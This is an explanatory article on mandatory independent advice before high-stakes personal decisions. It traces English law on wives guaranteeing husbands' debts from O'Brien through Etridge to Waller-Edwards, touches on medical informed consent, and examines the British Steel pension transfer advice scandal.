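# Mandatory independent advice before high-stakes personal decisions

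## Who is involved and what the advice is for

Mandatory independent advice requires a person to see an independent professional before taking a step with serious consequences for their money, body or family. Such requirements exist for people who guarantee a partner's debts, give up a secure pension, sign a prenuptial agreement, take out certain mortgages, file for bankruptcy, or seek particular operations, an abortion or an assisted death. Most leave the final decision to the person, but a few allow the professional to block it.

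### A signature in Slough

In the spring of 1987 Nicholas O'Brien, a chartered accountant in Slough, wanted a larger overdraft for a company in which he had an interest. The facts come from the Court of Appeal's *Barclays Bank Plc v O'Brien* (1992). In April his bank manager allowed the company £60,000 for a month, on the understanding that O'Brien was remortgaging his house, and noted that the "wife may be the problem". By mid-June the company owed over £98,000 and its cheques were bouncing. The manager then agreed to £135,000 if O'Brien guaranteed the company's debts and secured the guarantee with a second mortgage on the family home. O'Brien owned the home jointly with his wife Bridget, so she had to sign too.

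She did not want to sign. By her account, her husband kept following her and insisting that she do so. He told her that the charge would last only three weeks, and the trial judge found that he had also told her it was limited to £60,000. One day he stopped his car in front of her, and she refused again. The next day he found her in church and told her, in tears, that the company would go bankrupt and their son would lose his home. She went with him to the bank, where the papers were folded back to show where to sign. Nobody explained them, and she did not read them. One was a letter stating that the bank had recommended independent legal advice. Nobody had done so, although the manager had written to the branch asking staff to explain the documents and to suggest a solicitor if the couple had doubts. By October the company owed over £154,000, and in November the bank called in the guarantee.

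The situation was common. Greer (2017), in *Barclays Bank v O’Brien [1993]*, counted at least eleven appellate cases on the same issue in the eight years before the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided *O’Brien*.

Bridget O'Brien was the *decider*, the person who must take advice or undergo assessment before acting. Her husband and the bank were *interested parties*, who gain if the decider goes ahead. The bank stood to get security for a debt that was already going bad. It was also the natural *gatekeeper*, the party that must refuse to proceed until the advice or assessment has taken place. There was no *mandated adviser*, the professional whom the law requires the decider to see first.

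In 1993 the House of Lords ruled that a bank could not enforce its charge on Mrs O'Brien's house against her, because her husband had misled her about the charge. The bank had also not taken reasonable steps to check that she was signing freely and knew the true facts (Tan, 1993, *Creditor's rights against partners are restated*). English lenders now usually ask for a solicitor's confirmation in such cases, or they risk losing their security. The barrister Pavlovich (2025) describes how a Supreme Court ruling that year widened the range of loans affected.

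### Advice, certificates and approval

Requirements of this kind bind the decider to different degrees. Under plain advice, the decider must hear the adviser out but may then do as they like, and the gatekeeper needs to know only that the consultation happened. Certified advice adds a certificate, which is the adviser's written statement that they gave the advice, and the gatekeeper relies on it. The decider can still ignore the advice, but the adviser can refuse to sign, and the interested party can produce the certificate if the decider later goes to court. A favourable assessment differs in kind because nothing can go ahead unless the professional reaches a particular finding, for instance that a patient who asks for an assisted death meets the legal conditions.

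Judges have disagreed about how far certifying advice should also mean approving the decision. In 1998 the Court of Appeal held that a solicitor advising a wife in Mrs O'Brien's position had to satisfy himself that she was free from improper influence. If he could not, he had to advise her not to sign, refuse to act further if she persisted, and tell the bank that he had declined. The House of Lords rejected this in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a judgment on eight such cases. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion the other judges supported, said that a solicitor who thinks the deal is a bad one should tell the client why, and that the client then decides. Adults may enter financially unwise transactions for their own reasons. He kept one exception, which amounts to a limited veto. The solicitor should decline to act where it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging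 the wife.

Three other measures aim to prevent some of the same harms without an adviser. A disclosure leaflet supplies facts, but nobody checks whether the decider has read it. Mrs O'Brien signed what amounted to a written warning without reading it. The House of Lords insisted on a personal interview in 1993 partly because, as Tan reported, people often did not read written warnings and husbands sometimes intercepted them.

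A waiting period gives people time to decide, but it doesn't ensure that they hear from anyone new. Mrs O'Brien first heard of the charge in May or June, so she had weeks to think, but with only her husband's account of it.

Lord Nicholls accepted in the House of Lords that only a ban on wives guaranteeing their husbands' debts could ensure that none did so misled or under pressure. He thought the drawbacks of a ban were too great, because businesses with fewer than ten employees made up about 95 percent of all British businesses, and second mortgages on the owner's home were a significant source of money for starting them. A better argument for bans than the one he considered comes from medical ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* cites the philosopher David Velleman's claim that removing the option of voluntary euthanasia could increase patients' autonomy,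 because it frees them from family pressure to choose it. Mandatory advice leaves the option in place, so relatives can still press for it.

### Four things that can go wrong with a choice

There are four problems that advice might solve, and the O'Brien case contains all of them except haste.

Missing information is the simplest problem for advice to fix. Mrs O'Brien thought she was risking £60,000 for three weeks, but the guarantee behind the charge had no limit. A solicitor who had the papers could have corrected this in minutes. The solicitor would also have needed the bank's figures, since a wife may not know what her husband already owes.

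Another concern is pressure from someone the person trusts. The House of Lords observed that the trust and emotional interdependence of a marriage leave room for abuse. A wife in that position may know exactly what she is signing and still find that refusing would damage her marriage in a way no solicitor can repair.

A seller's one-sided argument is harder to catch, because each statement in it may be true or at least sincere. O'Brien told his wife that the company was doing well and that the manager just needed some security to show his superiors. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls thought some exaggeration was natural when a husband talks about his business's future, and he warned courts not to be too quick to treat it as misstatement. If the law allows this kind of salesmanship, someone else has to explain the case against the deal.

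Someone can make a one-sided case without being greedy. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman of a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal delivery. The doctor did not routinely mention this risk because she believed that women who knew of it would choose a caesarean section, which she thought was not in the mother's interest. The baby was born with serious disabilities, and the court held unanimously that the doctor should have warned the mother. Lady Hale added that nobody can consider a procedure in isolation from its alternatives. By that standard, an adviser should explain the alternatives to a deal as well as the deal itself.

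The last problem is haste. In *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, Maher and Puttick (2020) discuss the Australian case *Thorne v Kennedy*, in which a wealthy property developer presented his fiancée with a prenuptial agreement 11 days before their wedding and said the wedding was off if she did not sign. She saw a solicitor six days before the wedding. The High Court's joint judgment treated time to reflect on the advice as a factor alongside the advice itself. This seems right, because advice can come so late that the decider has no practical way to act on it.

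### Understanding the deal and signing anyway

Ms Thorne was well informed when she signed the agreement. Her solicitor had told her that it was "terrible", the worst the solicitor had ever seen, and that she should not sign it. Just over a month later her husband required a second agreement in much the same terms, and she signed that too, again against the solicitor's advice. She had come from the Middle East to marry him, and the trial judge found that without the relationship she would have had no job, visa, home or community. The High Court set aside both agreements in 2017, after the marriage had ended. All the judges found unconscionable conduct, which means taking unfair advantage of someone under a special disadvantage, and a majority also found undue influence.

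Undue influence is the legal ground for setting aside a transaction that someone entered because another person abused a position of trust or dominance. People try to influence each other all the time, as the House of Lords remarked in *Etridge*, and only certain means of doing so are undue. One form is open pressure, such as threats. The other requires no threat and occurs when a person relied on to look after someone's affairs uses that reliance to serve their own interests. The transaction need not be disadvantageous to the person influenced, though people rarely go to court otherwise.

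Since a judge can seldom know what a couple said to each other at home, courts may presume undue influence. If the person making the decision relied on the other in financial matters, and ordinary motives do not readily explain the deal, the other person must produce evidence to rebut the presumption. Radcliffe Chambers' *Undue Influence and Duress* (2019) quotes Lord Justice Ward's rough distinction between actual and presumed undue influence. To prove actual undue influence, the claimant must show that someone did something to "twist the mind" of the giver, while presumed undue influence is more about a failure to ensure that independent advice was available.

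Advice is often only a partial cure for another person's influence. Lord Nicholls said in the House of Lords that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence, and that whether advice had freed her from it was a question of fact in each case. Maher and Puttick base their analysis on this distinction between advice that informs a person and advice that emancipates her. Explaining the terms may inform the client, but to emancipate her the adviser generally also has to say whether the deal is wise. Even then, the influence that made her want to sign may also make her disregard the warning. In *Thorne*, the High Court treated the gap between what Ms Thorne understood and what she did as a possible sign of influence.

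Maher and Puttick record two objections to that reasoning. One is that it treats a woman as incapable of deciding even after a lawyer has told her everything. The other is that a stronger warning improves the client's chance of escaping the agreement later, so a shrewd client might sign a terrible one on purpose. The second objection seems weak for someone in Ms Thorne's position, because it assumes a calculating client, whereas the court found a woman with nowhere to go. The first is more serious, because many people hear good advice, reject it for reasons of their own, and would resent a court's suggestion that they could not decide for themselves.

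Lord Nicholls gave practical reasons for not asking solicitors to certify that a wife was free from influence. He said the questioning would outrage many wives, solicitors were not equipped for it, and the husband would end up paying for an inquiry that settled little. In the same House of Lords judgment, Lord Bingham said the required steps should virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the facts, but would only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. The certificate that English banks collect is therefore aimed mainly at missing information. It may also help a wife who is under pressure, if hearing from a stranger in private that she can refuse is enough to let her do so, but nobody is required to check whether it is.

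### Informed consent

Medicine's doctrine of informed consent covers some of the same ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines informed consent as consent from someone who is capable of deciding, has and understands the relevant information, and chooses voluntarily. Undue influence is a failure of voluntariness, so it can affect someone who understands the decision perfectly.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. Percentages alone don't determine whether a risk is material, and the doctor has to talk with the patient to find out. This duty falls on the person proposing the treatment,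 whereas mandatory independent advice has someone else do the explaining. *Montgomery* suggests a reason for this change, because the doctor in that case didn't mention a risk when she could predict what her patient would choose if told.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several justifications for requiring consent, and two of them have conflicting implications for mandatory advice. One is protection, because people usually know their own interests best and care about them most. The other is autonomy, because the choice is theirs whether or not they make it well. If the aim is protection, it is odd to let people ignore their advisers. If the aim is autonomy, forcing an adviser on an adult who does not want one needs defending, and many clients may not wish to have the documents fully explained, according to The Law Society's *Undue influence*, guidance for English solicitors.

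One solution, which the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is to consider only whether a person had the opportunity to choose well, regardless of how they used it. This fairly describes plain and certified advice, but it doesn't help with Ms Thorne's case, because she made full use of her opportunity both times.

### Did it work?

Any such requirement raises three questions. The first is whether people received real advice, which a signed certificate does not prove. Counsel for the wives in *Etridge* told the House of Lords that the advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the whole system was "a charade". Lord Nicholls did not go that far, but he called the quality of the legal advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals.

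The Law Society warns solicitors to expect some reluctance to sign once a client realises that the home is at risk, which suggests that advice sometimes changes decisions. But the trial judge in the O'Brien case could not say that Mrs O'Brien would have refused had she known the full extent of her commitment. Court judgments are a poor guide to the effect of advice, because a wife who listened to her solicitor and refused to sign has no charge to dispute and so never appears in the law reports. A count of people who decided not to go ahead after advice would help, ideally with a comparison to similar people who had no adviser.

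The last and hardest question is whether the changed decisions were better. Lord Nicholls pointed out that when the husband's business provides the family's income, a wife's affection and self-interest both incline her to support it. Refusing is not always wise, since it could sink a firm that would have recovered. A decision can be judged by the person's money or health some years later, by whether they regret it, or by what they would have chosen without pressure from others. These standards can conflict, as when a woman loses her house but says she would sign again.

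## Legal advice for people who guarantee a partner's debts

No English statute requires a wife to see a solicitor before she guarantees her husband's debts, but lenders press her to see one because they could otherwise lose their security. Lawyers call a person who guarantees someone else's debt a *surety*. Most of the sureties in the reported cases are wives, though the rules also cover husbands and unmarried partners.

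### Why banks avoided meeting the wife

In *O'Brien*, the husband was at fault, but the bank would bear the loss. A party who acts honestly can normally hold the other side to a contract. But the bank stood to gain from whatever the husband had told his wife, and it knew that a husband had many chances to talk to her privately.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech in the House of Lords in 1993, held that a bank was put *on inquiry* if it could see enough warning signs, and then had to take protective steps or risk losing its security. He found enough warning signs where a deal was on its face not to the wife's financial advantage and deals of that kind carried a substantial risk that the husband had wronged her to get her signature.

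Lord Browne-Wilkinson proposed that someone from the bank meet the wife privately, explain the risk and urge her to take independent advice. Counsel for Barclays objected that this was too heavy a burden, and he replied that he was not impressed. Lenders never adopted the meeting. In *Judgment*, Auchmuty (2010) tells this history through an imaginary opinion for the later *Etridge* case, written for a book of feminist judgments. She quotes Lord Justice Stuart-Smith's explanation in the Court of Appeal that a meeting was "likely to expose the bank to far greater risks" than those it wanted to avoid. An official who described the guarantee wrongly, or who noticed that the wife was frightened, would have given her a defence.

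Banks sent wives to solicitors instead, but nobody had told the solicitors what to cover. According to Rowan's doctoral thesis, *Commerce over Care* (University of Birmingham, 2021), solicitors only told wives that they could lose their homes or witnessed their signatures, often with the husband in the room. The courts tolerated this. In Mrs Moore's case, the Court of Appeal thought it enough that the lender reasonably believed she had received advice, although the lender had never asked a solicitor to confirm it. Auchmuty counts more than 20 undue influence cases in the Court of Appeal in the eight years after *O'Brien*.

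### The procedure since 2001

The House of Lords heard eight of these disputes together in *Royal Bank of Scotland Plc v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). Lord Bingham said the field needed, above all, minimum requirements that were clear, simple and practical.

Lord Nicholls first simplified the 1993 test, so that a bank is on inquiry whenever a wife offers to stand surety for her husband's debts. The same applies to any other non-commercial relationship between surety and debtor. The bank is on inquiry even if the debts belong to a company in which the wife is a shareholder or director, because those positions are a poor guide to who runs the business. A joint loan to the couple does not put the bank on inquiry unless the bank knows that the money is really for one of them.

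PLC Magazine (2025) sets out what a lender must do once it is on inquiry. The lender must write directly to the wife and tell her that, for its own protection, it wants a solicitor's written confirmation that the documents and their practical effect have been explained to her, and that the purpose is to prevent a later dispute over whether the guarantee binds her. It must also ask her to nominate a solicitor and wait for her answer.

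The lender must then give the solicitor financial information, which usually includes the husband's existing debts, his overdraft limit, the amount and terms of the new loan, and the information in the loan application. The husband must consent to this, and if he refuses, the transaction stops. If the lender suspects that the wife is under pressure, it must tell the solicitor why.

The case of Mrs Gill, one of the eight wives in *Etridge*, shows why the solicitor needs the figures. As Auchmuty recounts, her husband wanted to borrow £100,000 against the family home to move his second-hand car business. She argued with him about it, then agreed after the family solicitor had explained the charge to her in private. Both she and the solicitor thought the charge was for £36,000, which the couple could easily afford. She lost her appeal even though the solicitor's advice was competent only for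 a loan about a third of the true size.

Lord Nicholls described the contents of the solicitor's meeting with the wife as a "core minimum", a phrase that the Law Society of Scotland's *Risks in advising spouses* passed on to Scottish solicitors. The meeting must take place face to face, in plain language and without the husband. The solicitor should:

1. explain the documents and what could follow from signing them, including the loss of her home and her own bankruptcy;
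2. explain how serious the risk is, which means going through the purpose, size and main terms of the loan, the amount of her liability, the bank's freedom to increase the loan without asking her, the value of the home, and any other assets that could repay the debt;
3. tell her that she has a choice and that it is hers alone, and discuss how much her husband already owes;
4. ask whether she wants to go ahead, and whether she is content for the solicitor to write to the bank or would rather negotiate, for example over a lower limit on her liability or over which assets the bank must call on first.

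The fourth item gives a wife an option besides signing or refusing. She can tell her husband that the solicitor is asking the bank for a cap on the guarantee.

The certificate is the solicitor's letter to the bank. The solicitor must withhold it if the bank has not supplied the information or the wife has not authorised the letter. Solicitors must also stop acting for her if they have a conflict of interest, or in the "glaringly obvious" cases of wrongdoing where Lord Nicholls allowed them a limited veto. *PLC Magazine* goes further, advising that solicitors can and should refuse to act for a client who will not accept their advice. This sensibly protects the law firm, but it is hard to reconcile with Lord Nicholls's view that a wife may hear the advice and reject it.

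### One solicitor for both spouses

The solicitor who advises the wife may also be acting for her husband or for the bank. Lord Nicholls acknowledged two objections to this. A wife may speak less freely in front of her husband's solicitor, and a solicitor whose main client is the husband may unknowingly give her interests less weight.

He still allowed the practice, mainly because separate advice would often add significantly to the legal costs. He added that some wives are happier with a family solicitor than with a stranger, and that someone who knows the couple's history may advise them better. A central part of his reasoning was that a solicitor advising the wife owes duties to her alone while doing so, and must stop if other loyalties might inhibit the advice.

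The Court of Appeal had reached much the same result in 1998, reasoning that a couple with a secure marriage, supported by the husband's business, may have no real conflict of interest. Wong (2000), in *Legal Advice for Vulnerable Sureties*, thought that this treated the problem superficially. Better advice requires the solicitor to know more about the husband's finances and to share more of that information with the wife. But a solicitor who also acts for the husband must keep his confidences. Informed consent from both clients can resolve this conflict in law. Wong expected potential conflicts to become real more often as the standard of advice rose, and she noted that the courts left solicitors to judge their own independence.

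The *Etridge* procedure answers part of her objection, since the guarantee can't proceed unless the husband lets the bank release its figures. It doesn't cover what he has privately told his solicitor about the state of the business. Familiarity seems the weakest of Lord Nicholls's reasons, because a family solicitor may know the family mainly through the husband. His cost argument is better, though it depends on how much a second solicitor would charge for one meeting.

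### Relying on the certificate

Mrs Etridge, who gave the case its name, also lost her appeal. The bank had asked its own solicitors to explain the charge over her new house to her. The solicitor took her signature without explaining the charge, but certified to the bank that he had explained it. By Auchmuty's account, the bank released the money before his certificate arrived. Lord Scott held that there was no evidence that her husband had abused her trust, and that the bank was in any case entitled to rely on the solicitors' assurance. Auchmuty replies that the bank cannot have relied on a certificate it did not yet have when it paid out.

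Mrs Coleman, another of the eight, saw a solicitor's managing clerk. According to the trial evidence, the clerk asked Mr Coleman whether he had explained the documents to his wife. He said he had, and the clerk asked her to sign. She also lost her case. Reynolds Porter Chamberlain's *For Richer For Poorer Until Debt Do Us Part* (2001) reports Lord Hobhouse's observation that some wives had not known that a solicitor was acting for them, or that a certificate existed.

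Since *Etridge*, a lender has had to obtain the certificate before lending. *Lloyds TSB Bank v Holdgate* (2002) illustrates the risk of lending without one, although the transaction long predated the new rules. Mr and Mrs Holdgate had mortgaged their home to guarantee his business debts. The bank knew that a family solicitor had been involved, but it had no written confirmation that anyone had explained the charge to Mrs Holdgate. *PLC Magazine* points out that, for all the bank knew, the solicitor had merely watched her sign. The Court of Appeal set aside the bank's possession order so that a trial could examine her allegations.

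A lender that has the required confirmation from a solicitor need not investigate the quality of the advice, and a wife who received bad advice has to claim against the solicitor instead. In *Padden v Bevan Ashford*, a newly qualified solicitor gave Mrs Padden brief, free advice while she was under pressure from her husband. A partner in the firm later sent the confirmation, and the security remained valid.

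### Loans that are partly for one partner

The distinction between guarantees and joint loans left a gap in the law that the courts did not address until the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025). Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a property developer, in 2011. She had a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and savings of £150,000, which he persuaded her to exchange for a house he was building that already had a charge on it.

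In 2013 the couple remortgaged the house for £384,000. Bishop told the bank that the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy a second property. The bank also required him to use £39,500 of the loan, just over 10 percent, to clear debts that were his alone (£25,000 on his car and £14,500 on his credit card). He never bought the second property, and instead used part of the loan for a divorce payment to his former wife. The relationship ended, the couple fell into arrears, and in 2021 the bank sued for possession of the house, where Ms Waller-Edwards was still living.

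The trial judge found that Bishop had exercised undue influence over her, but the judge and two appeal courts held that the bank had not been on inquiry. The Court of Appeal considered the loan as a whole and decided, as a matter of fact and degree, that it was joint.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in June 2025. A lender is now on inquiry whenever it can see that more than a trivial amount of a non-commercial joint loan will pay off one borrower's own debts. Lady Simler reasoned that guaranteeing £39,500 of a partner's debts carries the same risk of undue influence whether or not a joint loan comes with it. She also thought that a lender should not have to estimate how likely undue influence is in each case. A lender must follow the whole *Etridge* procedure if it is on inquiry, and otherwise need do nothing. The useful question is whether one borrower has taken on a liability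 for nothing in return, because the lender can answer that from the application. It is usually much harder for the lender to find out who will benefit from the money.

The rule is easy to apply, but it only covers what a borrower discloses. The bank did not know about the divorce payment, so the payment did not affect the result. If Bishop had had no car loan or credit card debt to clear, the bank would have seen an ordinary joint remortgage, and no one would have had to advise Ms Waller-Edwards.

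*Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail* (Rowan, 2025) criticised this feature of the law before the Supreme Court ruled. Rowan cited a 2008 case in which a lender lost its security because its agent had met the borrower, a disabled woman, and noticed her passivity and misunderstanding. Lenders can avoid that risk by never meeting their customers, and the same incentive defeated the private meeting of 1993. Rowan wanted banks to speak to each partner, even when the couple present a loan as joint.

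Rowan also mentions that one solicitor acted for both Bishop and Ms Waller-Edwards on the remortgage, and that Bishop asked him to send the divorce payment without her knowledge. If the bank had followed the *Etridge* procedure, she could have nominated the same solicitor to advise her, provided he saw no conflict.

The decision has already come up in *Excel-A-Rate Business Services Ltd v Blaney*, which the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland decided in December 2025. A wife had signed ten guarantees for her husband's company and a deed putting the lender's claim on the family home ahead of her own. The trial judge found that she was "in thrall" to her husband and refused to enforce the deed. The appeal court enforced it, although the majority accepted the judge's finding of undue influence.

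Mrs Justice McBride, for the majority, explained that a judge may examine the quality of the advice when deciding whether it freed the wife from her husband's influence, but not when deciding whether the lender took reasonable steps. This limit applies if the lender holds a proper certificate and did not know that the advice was missing or inadequate. The court can therefore find that the advice did not free the wife and still allow the lender to enforce the deed. The judges disagreed about three of the ten guarantees, and the majority held some of the guarantees unenforceable.

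### How solicitors give the advice

Court reports contain little about what happens when solicitor and client meet, because the certificate closes off most questions about the meeting. Rowan's thesis was the first study after *Etridge* of how solicitors deliver this advice. She interviewed 28 solicitors who had advised sureties, defended former sureties against repossession, or both. She looked for participants through solicitors named in reported cases, through a survey and by approaching others at random. She also asked the interviewees about three hypothetical cases, involving missing financial information, a client in tears and a clearly vulnerable client.

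Rowan found a wide gap between Lord Nicholls's instructions and what solicitors did. Sureties did not typically choose their own solicitors, and the interviewees had different ideas about what the advice had to include. Most seemed to treat the advice as a box-ticking step in completing the loan. Rowan suggests several reasons. Some solicitors rarely gave this advice and handled it as they would a commercial client's business. Others put their own interests first, and she discusses their reliance on referrals and worries about liability. Her interviewees also described how hard it is for a former surety to resist repossession or sue the solicitor. She concludes that *Etridge* has done more for lenders than for sureties.

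Legal Futures' *Solicitors “letting down” women subjected to economic abuse* reports that Rowan, in a later article from this research, said most of the solicitors wanted to see themselves as "facilitators and not frustrators" of transactions.

Interviews with 28 solicitors cannot show how common bad advice is, and those who defend repossessions mostly see the cases that went wrong. But people usually make their own work sound better than it is, so the solicitors' unflattering account deserves some weight. The biggest gap is that Rowan did not interview clients, so her findings don't show how many women decided not to sign after meeting a solicitor.

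The lawyer Nelson Enonchong was more optimistic. He inferred from the fall in reported cases after 2001 that banks had largely followed the prescribed steps and that the old problems had gone. Rowan replies that reforms to civil procedure were pushing parties to settle out of court at the same time. Another explanation is that a proper certificate leaves a wife with little to argue about, so fewer cases would reach court even if the advice had not improved.

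### Pressure at home

The most basic objection to the *Etridge* procedure is that explaining a document does not change the reasons a frightened or loyal wife has for signing it. The best evidence in Rowan's account comes from Belinda Fehlberg's *Sexually Transmitted Debt* (1997), for which she interviewed 22 sureties, 20 of them women, as well as borrowers, lenders and lawyers. The wives often felt they had no choice if their husbands were to get the loans, and many cared more about the marriage than about their own finances. Two sureties were visibly upset while signing in front of a solicitor, who carried on regardless. One solicitor told Fehlberg that an English solicitor "would pretend not to notice".

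Fehlberg's interviews predate *Etridge*, and the core minimum may have improved such meetings since, but it cannot have changed the wives' reasons for signing. Lord Bingham accepted this when he said the remaining risk of coercion was low enough that the lender could properly proceed. His judgment concerns what is fair to the lender and does not help a wife whose husband has threatened to leave her.

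Advice can still help someone under pressure, if only because she can blame the solicitor if she refuses to sign. How much it helps depends largely on how far the solicitor goes beyond explaining the documents. *Women secure home rights in Lords test case* (The Times, 2001) quoted a Mr Holt, who had wanted wives to get separate, hard advice. He thought the advice should sometimes be to let the husband go bankrupt, keep the wife's half of the house, and rebuild their lives with that. This is much more useful than an explanation of the documents to a wife who believes her family will be ruined unless she signs, because it gives her an alternative that her husband probably hasn't mentioned.

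Advice can also push a reluctant wife towards agreeing. Mrs Gill had been resisting her husband until she saw the solicitor. She agreed after the solicitor calmly explained the loan, which sounded affordable.

### Would stricter rules stop the lending?

The standard reply to demands for more protection is that banks would stop accepting homes as security if they could not rely on a wife's signature, which would harm small businesses in the way Lord Nicholls feared a ban would. Auchmuty doubts this, arguing that lenders threaten to restrict credit whenever anyone suggests they should take more care, but have never done so. She compares the reaction to *Williams & Glyn's Bank v Boland*, a 1980 decision that made lenders check whether a wife living in the house owned a share of it. Solicitors complained about the work and the cost, but they changed their practice, and twenty years later the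 complaints had stopped.

This is suggestive, but one false alarm doesn't prove that the next will be false too. How much a stricter rule would cost also depends on the rule. Requiring a wholly separate solicitor for the wife would probably do little harm to lending. Rowan found that lenders set stricter conditions for the solicitor's independence than the House of Lords had, and many now ask even business guarantors, whom the procedure does not cover, to get advice. They would be unlikely to do this voluntarily if it made the loans unprofitable. Lady Simler thought in 2025 that lenders could follow the procedure simply and inexpensively, though Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* predicted that her ruling would increase the burden on retail banks.

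The warning about lending is most plausible if courts could examine the advice behind a solicitor's certificate. A lender cannot know how well a solicitor explained a guarantee in a private meeting, so it could lose its security years later because the solicitor was careless.

Auchmuty's proposal avoids this problem. She would stop banks from taking unlimited guarantees from people in a wife's position, because she argues that no solicitor with the wife's interests at heart would advise her to sign one. A fixed limit would reduce what some husbands could borrow, but the bank would know the limit before it lent.

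## Financial advice before transferring a defined-benefit pension

British pension trustees rely on an adviser's certificate much as banks do, but an Act of Parliament makes the pension advice compulsory. Since 2015, most people who want to swap a secure workplace pension for cash have had to see a financial adviser first. In 2017 and 2018, almost 8,000 members of the British Steel Pension Scheme made this swap, nearly all after taking advice. The regulator later estimated that 46 percent of the advice was unsuitable.

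### What a member gives up

A defined-benefit pension pays a promised income for life, based on salary and years of service. The income usually rises with inflation, and a surviving dependant usually gets a pension too. If the scheme's investments do badly, the employer has to pay in more. In a defined-contribution pension, the member has a pot of money and bears the investment risk. A transfer permanently exchanges the promised income for a lump sum in a defined-contribution pension.

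Suppose a scheme promises a woman of 65 an income of £12,000 a year for life, rising with inflation regardless of investment returns, and offers her £300,000 to leave. She takes the money and draws the same income from it. If her investments only keep up with inflation after charges, the money runs out after 25 years, when she is 90. If they beat inflation by 2 percent a year, it lasts until she is about 100, and if they lag inflation by 1 percent a year, until she is about 87. If they fall by a fifth at the start and then grow in line with inflation, it runs out when she is 85.

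However, if she died at 70 and her investments had kept up with inflation, her children would inherit about £240,000, whereas the scheme would normally pay only a pension to a surviving partner. A transfer can therefore suit someone who is seriously ill or has plenty of other secure income.

The lump sum, or transfer value, is an estimate of what the promised income is worth today. Actuaries assume a rate of return, called the discount rate, and work out how much money would pay the pension if it grew at that rate. If they expect a member to draw £12,000 a year for 25 years, the transfer value is £12,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^−25) / r, where r is the discount rate above inflation. This approaches £300,000 as r approaches zero, and is about £209,000 when r is 3 percent. The offer for the same pension therefore looks much larger when interest rates are low.

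Few people can judge such an offer alone. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial advisers, told MPs in 2022 that advice on a transfer was "the most complex piece of advice people can take". The remark appears in a report by the Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the FCA.

### The £30,000 rule

In April 2015 the government gave people aged 55 and over more freedom to draw on defined-contribution pots instead of buying an annuity, an insurer's promise of an income for life. Members of defined-benefit schemes could get this freedom only by transferring out. Section 48 of the Pension Schemes Act 2015 was meant to stop them doing so rashly. For pensions worth more than £30,000, it requires the scheme's trustees to check that the member has received "appropriate independent advice" before they pay out.

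The adviser's firm needs specific permission from the FCA for this work. The trustees collect the firm's written confirmation that it gave the advice and check that it has the permission. They do not have to ask what the adviser recommended, and a member is free to transfer even if the adviser recommended against it.

The FCA regulated the content of the advice. Its rules required advisers to assume a transfer was unsuitable unless they could clearly show that it was in the client's best interests. In June 2017, a few months before the steelworkers had to choose, the FCA proposed dropping this assumption, but in March 2018 it decided to keep it.

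Officials have described the purpose of compulsory advice in two ways. *Pension transfer advice*, an FCA consultation on advisers' fees, says the aim is to prevent members from transferring against their own best interests. *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, an evaluation by FCA economists (Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson, 2025), gives a more modest aim, which is to fully inform members so that they are less likely to make bad decisions. The first aim is much more demanding because it requires the adviser to be right and the client to listen. Ms Thorne ignored good advice from her solicitor, while many steelworkers followed bad advice.

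### The steelworkers' choice

Most of what follows comes from *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. In March 2016 the scheme's sponsor, Tata Steel, announced that it was looking at ways to restructure its loss-making British business. The scheme had about 130,000 members, £13.3 billion in assets and about £14 billion in liabilities. An employer that would otherwise become insolvent can sometimes separate from its pension scheme, which then usually enters the Pension Protection Fund, a rescue fund that pays somewhat reduced pensions. In August 2017 The Pensions Regulator, which oversees schemes but not financial advisers, approved the main terms of Tata's separation.

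An exercise called Time to Choose followed, from October to 22 December 2017. Members could move to a new scheme, with similar pensions but smaller annual rises, or stay in the old one, which was due to enter the rescue fund. About 44,000 members who had stopped building up a pension but had not begun to draw one could instead transfer their pensions out altogether, if they sent in their paperwork by 16 February 2018.

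Transfer offers averaged £365,000, and some were worth more than £1 million. Transfer values had risen because the trustees moved to safer investments in April 2017, which lowered the discount rate. Members had little trust in Tata, and some had recently lost favourable terms for early retirement. Rumours spread that the rescue fund would be a disaster for them. Most members had little experience with pension decisions or financial advisers.

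The FCA's evidence indicates that in 30 percent of the transfers, members met their adviser through an introducer, a third party who finds clients for advice firms. Consumer representatives told the National Audit Office that people approached members outside their workplace, sometimes offering a free meal. The FCA had warned advice firms in August 2016 about taking business from unauthorised introducers, but the practice was legal.

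A steelworker whom the National Audit Office calls John had worked for the company for 38 years and had a pension worth £600,000. In June 2017 an adviser offered him rugby tickets and a night away if he agreed to transfer. The adviser asked nothing about his finances, family or retirement plans, and guaranteed that the new pension would not lose money. John signed after two 20-minute meetings. By 2020 his pot had fallen by £80,000 and the adviser was insolvent.

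Most of the advisers used contingent charging, meaning that clients paid only if they transferred. An adviser who told a member to stay earned nothing, so the mandatory advice came from someone with a financial interest in the transfer. About 79 percent of the members who took advice left the scheme.

In the ten years to March 2017, an average of 166 members a year transferred out of the scheme. Then 7,834 transferred out, taking £2.8 billion with them. The FCA estimates that around 7,700 members left after taking advice.

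At least 369 firms had advised them, and 235 of those handled fewer than ten transfers each. Only five were large enough for the FCA to deal with regularly. The FCA had no figures on how many people were asking to transfer, because the pension trustees held that data. The trustees answered to The Pensions Regulator, which did not collect the data in real time either. From November the FCA sent staff to the steel towns, held seminars for 151 advisers and persuaded ten high-risk firms to stop giving transfer advice.

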